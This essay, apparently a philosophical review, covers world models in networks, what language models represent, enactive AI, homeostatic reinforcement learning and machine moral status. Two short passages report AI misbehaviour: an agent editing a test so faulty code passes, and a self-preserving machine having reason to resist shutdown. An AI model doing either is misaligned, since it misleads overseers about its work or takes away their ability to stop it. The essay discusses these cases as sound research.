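A probe shows whether a network has the right information about one position at a time, but not whether that information is consistent across positions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested for this consistency in networks trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides.

Suppose two taxis take different routes to the same corner and have the same destination. Any directions that are valid for one from there are valid for the other, so a network with a coherent street map should accept the same directions after both routes. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a network trained on random routes. It passed every time when they checked only the next turn, but only half the time when they checked longer sequences of turns. A network can therefore give valid directions at every corner without having a coherent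 map.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello networks. The network trained on random games had recovered the true structure of the game, but the one trained on championship games had not. When the researchers replaced a predicted move with another legal one, the random-game network still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately. Yet Li and colleagues' probes had read the board from the championship network with about 90 per cent accuracy, so a good probe score doesn't guarantee a coherent model.

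One likely reason for the difference is that experts avoid most of the moves the rules allow, so their games rarely show what happens after a bad move. This would fit the results on evolved perceivers and trained agents, which need fewer distinctions when they have fewer tasks. But the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

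According to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests that even the better network uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. Even then, editing its representation of the board changed its predictions, so it apparently used both the board and some shortcuts. A network that combines methods in this way can still behave coherently if the methods agree often enough.

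Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. In Newton's theory, the force on a planet falls to a quarter when its distance from its star doubles. The network's predicted forces fitted a nonsensical law instead.

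*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which follows up this result, notes that the failure occurred even in a network trained on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Such networks are tiny by current standards, so neither the taxi result nor the planet result shows how coherent today's models are. The paper also contrasts Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses with Newton's explanation of them by forces, and argues that a network's built-in biases guide what it learns.

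The training task matters as well. Predicting the path of an undisturbed planet requires only its ellipse. Forces become important when something changes, such as when another star passes by. On Shea's theory, the network probably didn't misrepresent gravity when it predicted orbits, because none of its states had the function of tracking force. Similarly, the robot could ignore the wallpaper until its owner started rewarding it for the colour.

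### What would make "Warsaw" a mistake

Ordinary language models also have internal structures that match the world, such as directions in their activity that correspond to latitude or to the order of historical events. Iwan Williams warns that such matches are easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but they would not represent the asteroids. He argues that a match gives a state content only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success at some task must depend on how well they match the relations in the world.

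There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted a vector that a model added to its internal activity when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts often moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" or from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

The second condition depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. The table adds to his example a model whose task is to please human raters.

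| The model's task | Is "Warsaw" still a success? |
|---|---|
| Predict the most probable next word | Yes, because most people still write "Warsaw" |
| Give answers that human raters approve | Yes, until the raters hear the news |
| Give true answers | No |

Like Shea, Williams determines a system's task from its history. Training on next-word prediction rewards a likely word whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Human raters prefer honest answers, so training on their ratings can favour an answer because it is true. Mollo and Millière argued for a similar view in 2025. As Millière and Buckner explain, this view implies that a language model needs neither a body nor a camera to represent the world, and that having them isn't enough. It needs a learning history that selects some of its states for tracking the world.

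The weak point in this argument is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If all of them think that Warsaw is still the capital, training will favour "Warsaw" over the truth. This suggests that some states represent the world as people describe it. Shea's theory gives a partial answer, because it appeals to whatever best explains why the behaviour stabilised. If raters are usually right because they check the facts, the facts are part of that explanation. The case is stronger when developers train models to write programs and check the programs by running them, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

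However, the training task alone doesn't determine what a model represents. A model trained only to predict text might still represent the real capitals because doing so helps it predict the text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the right answer and then change it.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's internal states represent the world or patterns in text. Sydney probably appears near "Australia" in text more often than Canberra does, so the real relation between countries and capitals differs from the pattern of words. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to match one or the other more closely and see which change improved its performance more.

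A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues came close to testing whether a model's internal states are about places or only about words. They shifted a model's state for a city away from the city's true latitude and longitude, and the model got worse at naming the country the city was in. But they didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing word associations. They also scored the answers for truth, although the models had learned only to predict text. The experiment shows that the geographical information matters to the model's answers, but not that it is about places rather than words.

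Errors can provide further evidence. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Millière and Buckner suggest a test that can be used once a theory has specified what the model's internal state is supposed to track. Researchers check whether a probe reads the wrong value from the state, then correct only that value. If the model now says "Canberra", a misrepresentation probably caused its original answer.

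### What makers and users decide

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of science, where models are tools that people use to learn about something else. He thinks that what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, not just on users' intentions. A map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon when someone misuses it to find her way around Brussels. He thinks the makers of a language model largely set these norms when they filter its training data and train it on human ratings. In his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate text, and a conversation with a chatbot is a game of make-believe about how such text might continue.

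One of his reasons is that models work with tokens, such as the pieces "und", "es" and "ired" of the word "undesired", and pieces of words don't stand for things in the world. But by the same reasoning, the word "Venus" wouldn't refer to a planet, because its letters don't stand for parts of one. He also says that false answers should not count as defects, since the models aren't designed to be accurate about the world. But he accepts that factual constraints help determine which text is appropriate. If makers want a chatbot to give correct answers, a false answer is a defect by their norms.

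Ruyant's account is more convincing about the model as a whole than about its parts. A thermometer's makers decide that it is for measuring a patient's temperature, but the mercury expands with heat whatever they intend. Similarly, norms can make a chatbot a tool for generating text even though some of its internal states track cities.

M. Beatrice Fazi, by contrast, thinks that a language model organises its material into a self-contained whole, "not the world as such but a world". This comes close to constitutive dependence, since the model's world would exist only through its own activity. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson criticises this view, using Donald Davidson's argument against separate conceptual schemes. He holds that the model's words concern the same world as ours, even if imperfectly. The Kraków example supports this claim, because a correction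 from a newspaper would make no sense if the model's "Warsaw" belonged to another world. Denson leaves open whether the model represents our world.

### Text as water from a river

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) give an enactive argument against treating language models as users of language. They think engineers assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. For enactivists, language is something people do together. Birhane and McGann compare it to a flowing river and say that water taken out of it, however much, is no longer the river.

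They find three features of human language that models lack:

- Embodiment: people learn to talk through shared physical activity, and can point at things when words fail.
- Participation: speakers work out meanings together, and one study found a request for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation.
- Precarity: speakers have something at stake, such as their standing with others.

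Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use to get past a platform's filters, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". These words spread because people badly want to keep talking about these subjects and their readers share enough experience to guess what the words mean. Birhane and McGann argue that a model is under no such pressure, and so would not invent new words for this reason.

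Some of their evidence is dated, including a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 and a study in which over 90 per cent of the jokes that ChatGPT told were the same 25. Current models may do much better, but the main argument doesn't depend on these examples, because a model could tell excellent jokes and still have nothing at stake.

A good reply, as far as representation is concerned, is that text may preserve a lot of information about the activities it came from, even though reading it is not the same as taking part in them. A chemist can find out what is in a river from a bucket of its water. Similarly, a network recovered the state of the board from records of Othello games.

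The reply has limits, because text often leaves out tone of voice, glances at objects and the things that friends leave unsaid. Models that also learn from sound and video can recover some of this, though they still wouldn't be taking part. Birhane and McGann's claim that models don't participate in language as people do is better supported than their claim that nothing in a model tracks the physical world, which doesn't follow from the first.

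### One model and many speakers

A language model can write as a surgeon, a patient or the patient's worried brother. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that the underlying model can play any number of them. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers several yes-or-no questions. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the chatbot may name a different one that fits all the same answers because, unlike a human player, it never had a particular object in mind.

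The example applies less well to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since they can write down an object at the start and stick to it. But the more general point still holds. Ruyant notes that developers usually introduce the "helpful AI assistant" in a hidden text that describes a conversation between two participants. Without that text, a model continuing from "I am" will usually write as a fictional human.

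The Othello network handles black and white equally well because it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to whoever is about to move. A language model may do something similar, since it has to keep track of who is speaking, what they have said and what they know. It can do this for many speakers without being any of them, so its use of "I" is no better evidence of a self than the Othello network's encoding of discs as "mine".

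A chatbot can have egocentric content that is true or false of the system itself. The sentence "I can search the web" is true only if the operator has connected the chatbot to a search tool. If the chatbot treats the last year in its training data as the current year, it may suggest a meeting date that has already passed. This is the same kind of problem that Perry's professor had, who knew when the meeting started but not that it was starting now. By contrast, when the chatbot plays a retired sailor and writes "I grew up in Hull", the sentence is false of the machine but true in the story.

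A chatbot has a position made up of its place in a conversation, the date and the tools it can use. Training can also give its usual character stable opinions and manners. But a few lines of instructions can often replace that character, whereas an actor who plays a king keeps her own identity and bodily needs, such as hunger.

The ability to write from many standpoints may also affect how a model stores information. A model can use the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland to answer a tourist, to mark a pupil's homework or to write dialogue for a character who gets it wrong. Millikan thought that a purely descriptive state is useful only to a creature that can combine it with different goals. If she is right, it is useful for a model that plays many characters to store such facts in a form that isn't tied to any one character.

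## Whether an artificial system can have needs that organise its view of the world

Enactivists think that an organism's surroundings have significance for it because it has to stay alive. A bacterium has only one standpoint, because it has only one life to keep going. If enactivists are right, a machine can have a view of the world in this sense only if something in it plays the role that staying alive plays for an organism. A language model can write from thousands of standpoints, but nothing good or bad happens to it whichever one it takes.

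### Two requirements for enactive AI

By the 2000s many roboticists had given up on programs that reasoned about stored facts, and were building robots that responded directly to what their sensors picked up. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, accept that this approach made robots more robust, but deny that it gave them a perspective. One of their examples is a robot with two extra inputs labelled "hunger" and "thirst". Both inputs affect the robot's behaviour, but the first counts as hunger only because the designer labelled it that way.

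Froese and Ziemke also discuss an imaginary robot that must keep moving around a table without falling off. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had counted such a robot as cognitive because its sensations trigger actions that keep it within a limit. Froese and Ziemke object that if the experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table, then by this standard it would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. The objection is good against the added rule but weaker against the original limit, since a fall could smash the robot whatever the experimenter had decided.

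They propose two requirements, which they consider necessary for sense-making but perhaps not sufficient:

- Constitutive autonomy: the system must produce and maintain its own identity, as a cell does.
- Adaptivity: the system must regulate its dealings with its surroundings in relation to the limits of its viability.

Engineers have made more progress with adaptivity. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots that approached lights and whose artificial neurons each had a preferred range of activity. When a neuron left its range, its incoming connections changed. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, so the robots moved away from the light and their neurons left the preferred range. The connections kept changing until activity settled, and some robots began to approach lights again, although their sensors had never been swapped during evolution. But the preferred range had no necessary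 link with finding light, so a network could bring its neurons back into range while the robot went on avoiding the light.

Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the hard problem of enactive AI. An engineer can't meet the requirement by designing an agent or evolving one with an algorithm, because both methods specify the agent from outside. She has to create conditions in which an agent forms itself. EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest raw biomass, does not qualify, because it is still the same robot when it runs out of food and stops, whereas a living thing that stops its activity is no longer alive. This slightly overstates the contrast, since a frozen embryo can stop developing for years and then resume.

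### Judging success and setting the standard

Rafiee and Sutton compare current AI with four enactive ideas. The first is that experience is continual interaction with the world. The second is that action and perception are inseparable, meaning that agents perceive by acting. The third is autonomy, which means that an agent maintains itself and that its needs shape what it perceives. The fourth is embodiment, which means that the body determines which actions are possible and therefore which features of the world matter.

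They find reinforcement learning closer to these ideas than supervised learning, because its agents gather their own data by acting instead of learning from examples people chose and labelled. In discussing autonomy, they distinguish whether a system can judge its own success from whether the standard of success is its own.

| System | Can it judge how well it is doing? | Where does the standard come from? |
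|---|---|---|
| Supervised learner | Only by comparison with people's labels | The labels |
| Thermostat | Yes, from moment to moment | The target someone set |
| Reinforcement learning agent | Yes, including delayed effects of its actions | The reward function someone wrote |
| Organism, on the enactive view | Yes | Its need to maintain itself |

Rafiee and Sutton group language models with supervised learners, saying that they learn by imitating text and can't evaluate their own outputs without external signals. That is a fair description of a model trained only to predict the next word, but not of the models in use in 2026. Developers also train models by reward, for example on whether the programs they write run correctly. A model working as a programming agent can write a test, run it, read the error message and correct its program before anyone sees it.

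They could answer that a test result is an external signal, but animals rely on external signals too. A cat looks under its paws to find out whether it has caught a mouse. Researchers can also partly predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. The model therefore holds some information about its own success without any outside signal, although it may not use that information.

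Language models can judge their own success to some extent, but the standard still comes from their developers. An agent sometimes departs from what its developers wanted, for instance by editing a test so that a faulty program passes. It then satisfies the measure they chose but not their aim, and this doesn't make passing the test one of the agent's own needs.

Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning still falls short of enactive ideas in other ways, because most systems perceive first and then act, and engineers treat the body as an implementation detail. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggest it might concern the battery, the hardware or what the machine has learned.

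### Rewards that come from needs

One way to make a reward less arbitrary is to derive it from the state of the agent's body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar. Each condition has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's drive is its distance from these set points:

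D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the present level of condition i, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n are numbers that adjust how quickly drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose water is the only condition, m and n are both 1, and an animal has 70 units of water and a set point of 100. A drink of 20 units reduces its drive from 30 to 10, so the reward is 20. A second drink of 20 units takes it to 110, which is again 10 away from the set point, so the reward is 0. The value of the same amount of water therefore depends on the animal's need, just as the value of sugar depends on a bacterium's metabolism.

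The formula needs one addition before it favours staying healthy. Consider two plans for the same animal.

| Plan | Water after each step | Reward at each step | Total | Total if the second reward counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink now, then rest | 90, then 90 | 20, then 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cross a desert, then drink | 40, then 90 | −30, then 50 | 20 | −5 |

If both steps count equally, the totals depend only on where the animal starts and finishes, so a plan that nearly kills it can score as well as a safe one. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when later rewards count for less, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the animal closest to its set points, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

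An animal with such needs has to learn about its surroundings. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to warm up when they noticed the cue, so the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue alone, and the animals became too warm. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in simulation. The ninth-day response is naturally described as a mistake about what was coming, so a need can give a creature states that are correct or incorrect about the world. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) concludes more generally that anything that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment, though in a sense of "model" closer to enactive meaning than to an inner picture.

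*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, describes later simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of having to find food, and reports that the method also works in real robots. They say it does without a reward system defined outside the agent's body. But in a simulation, engineers still choose the internal conditions, the set points and the formula. Having 70 units of water is worse than having 100 only because they wrote the program that way.

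### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that have to preserve themselves and can register threats to their own condition. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio expect such a machine to need something like feelings to guide it.

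In a later experiment, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, put a network's ability to learn at stake. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At intervals, the network labelled a digit and worked out how a digit with that label should change the learning rate. It then tested on recent examples whether the new rate would make it more accurate, and accepted or rejected the digit accordingly. The researchers kept swapping labels, so that every picture of a zero might now count as a nine.

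When the labels stayed fixed, this network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one with a constant learning rate. With 500 label swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network fell almost to chance while this one kept learning. Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to vulnerability, but their published pseudocode suggests that it may simply come from being able to adjust the learning rate. In the pseudocode, an accepted digit changes the learning rate in the way the network's own label implies, even if that label is wrong, so a misread digit never has an effect other than the predicted one. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate.

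In *Emergent Cooperative Thermoregulation in Lunar Swarm Robotics*, Jeger, Holt and Puck (2026) gave twenty simulated robots a more bodily problem, which was to survive a 354-hour lunar night with surroundings at −178 °C. A robot died if it cooled below −40 °C. Each robot sensed its own temperature and stored energy, its exposure to the sky, and the position and condition of its neighbours. The only reward, given at the end of the night, was the average temperature of the five coldest robots. The robots learned to huddle and to keep changing places between the sheltered middle and the exposed edge, as emperor penguins do.

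| Behaviour | Stored energy each robot needed for all 20 to survive |
|---|---|
| Staying scattered | 2,365 kJ |
| Huddling without moving | 1,771 kJ |
| Learned behaviour | 1,120 kJ |
| A rule the researchers wrote by hand | 1,112 kJ |

The robots did equally well without a shared landmark, so information about their immediate surroundings was enough. But the training algorithm compared the results of many simulated nights and adjusted a network that all the robots shared, so no robot was learning to save itself, and the process was more like natural selection. The reward also measured warmth rather than survival. When Jeger and colleagues used too few trials in training, the score kept improving while the number of surviving robots fell to zero.

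Software can also maintain itself in a sense. *Dalek* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds damaged parts from a stored description and produces offspring that inherit it. The program comes closer than the lunar robots to producing its own identity, but each repair works toward a target fixed beforehand. In one demonstration, another copy restarted a machine that had been killed. If a program can be restarted from a stored description, stopping is a much smaller loss for it than death is for a cell, which can't be put back together once its contents have diffused.

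Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, want agents to face irreversible losses. Damage would change how such an agent senses, decides and moves, and the agent could not be reset after death. They expect it to keep as many future options open as possible, and therefore to learn how its world works. This is consistent with the theorem that agents need causal knowledge to cope with changed environments.

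They also expect vulnerable agents to care for others, because others can expand what an agent can do. But this gives an agent reason to help others only if they are useful to it, and a very powerful agent might not need anyone. The simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) suggest that others' distress must also affect the agent's own state. Agents that could only observe a partner's internal state did not help it, but they did help when its distress affected their own state, through a link the researchers had built in. A machine that needs to survive also has a reason to resist being switched off. Man and colleagues raise this worry about robots built for self-preservation, and suggest giving such robots empathy as well.

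### Whether a need has to belong to a living thing

Thompson ties having a perspective to having a living body, because he thinks events can be good or bad only for something that maintains itself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it likely, though not certain, that only living things are conscious. He calls this view biological naturalism, a term he takes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Being You* (2021), Seth argues that the brain's most basic predictions concern the body's own condition and help keep it alive, and that emotions are how these predictions feel. On his view, a computer simulation of a brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated storm isn't wet.

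Seth's account of emotion is plausible, but it is less clear that feeling therefore requires life. Human feelings might be linked to regulating a body because the body is alive, or because any system that regulates a vulnerable body in the right way has feelings. Studying humans can't settle which explanation is right, because every human who regulates a body in this way is also alive.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends a stricter version of the living-body view, on which even a robot made of biological parts would understand nothing if an engineer had assembled it. On this version, to understand anything, a system must organise and maintain itself, and so "actually have something at stake".

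Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. A woman whose kidneys have failed still needs clean blood when a machine cleans it. Functionalists can say that if self-maintenance matters, it matters as a form of organisation that a machine could also have. Froese and Ziemke state their requirements in terms of organisation, and report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

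There is good reason to doubt that simulating an organism would be enough to create needs. In Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria, food is a number in a computer, and the computer keeps running whether the cells thrive or starve. This objection would not apply to a robot that repaired its own hardware and had to find its own electricity. Thompson and the functionalists could agree that such a robot had needs, even if they disagreed about whether it was conscious.

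Functionalists about consciousness often appeal to a thought experiment that David Chalmers developed. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. She goes on talking and acting as before, so it would be odd if her consciousness had faded without her noticing. Seth replies that neurons do more than pass on signals. Some seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a chip that did everything a neuron does might need a metabolism too. This is a good reason to think the operation may be impossible, but it doesn't establish which of a neuron's functions consciousness depends on.

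Others point out that organisms did not choose their standards either. Evolution gave people hunger, much as a designer gives a robot a reward function. Farmers bred dairy cows to produce milk, but going hungry is still bad for the cow. Rafiee and Sutton's question about whose standard it is therefore combines two separate questions, where the standard came from and whether failing to meet it is bad for the system itself.

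Most reward functions do badly on the second point. If an engineer stops rewarding a robot for standing at the window and rewards it for blue wallpaper instead, the robot is no worse off. But a cow that stops eating will die, whatever the farmer wants. A robot on the real Moon would be an intermediate case, because its designers decide whether it tries to stay warm, but not whether the cold damages its electronics.

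Some critics doubt that enactivists have explained purposes even in organisms. *Living systems* argues that the dynamic relation between an organism and its environment doesn't justify describing the organism in terms of purposes. If that is right, enactivists can't use that relation alone to explain why a cow has purposes and a robot doesn't.

### Needs, feelings and moral status

A being has moral status if the way others treat it matters for its own sake. Having representations is probably not enough. The Othello network represents a board, but hardly anyone would think it wrong to delete the network. Having a point of view is probably not enough either, if that only means having egocentric content. The Othello network has such content too, since it represents discs as "mine" or "yours".

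A being has interests if things can go better or worse for it. On the enactive view, a bacterium has minimal interests, but people generally don't think they wrong bacteria by killing them. Some environmental philosophers think that every living thing counts morally, and they would have reason to include an artificial cell. Most other philosophers base moral status on consciousness, especially the capacity to feel pleasure or suffering.

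*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) discusses the difference between a robot with a low battery and one that feels bad about it. One suggestion is to route every problem, such as low power or being stuck, through one central state modelled on the insula, a region of the human brain that helps sense the body's condition. The paper concedes that a programmed list of bad states and matching responses would presumably still not amount to feeling.

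If Seth is right, today's robots and language models are very unlikely to feel anything or to have any moral status that depends on feeling. But the more lifelike engineers make a machine, the more seriously they have to take the possibility that it suffers. Man and Damasio's proposal would then be risky for the machines as well as for people. Seth has argued that nobody should set out to build conscious AI. Thompson distinguishes making sense of surroundings from being able to feel, so on his view an artificial cell could have a perspective and interests without being able to suffer.

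Functionalists can't rule out moral status for a machine just because it isn't alive. In their view, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a language model with no body might be conscious, and a robot that had to find its own electricity might not be. To judge either case, functionalists need a theory of which organisation produces consciousness, and they don't agree on one.

The view that a designer's objective is as good a standard as evolution's has the fewest consequences for ethics. It explains how a machine's states can be correct or mistaken, but leaves open whether a mistake is bad for the machine. Someone who treated every trained objective as an interest would have to say that a spam filter has an interest in catching spam, and that its owner should consider this interest before switching it off.
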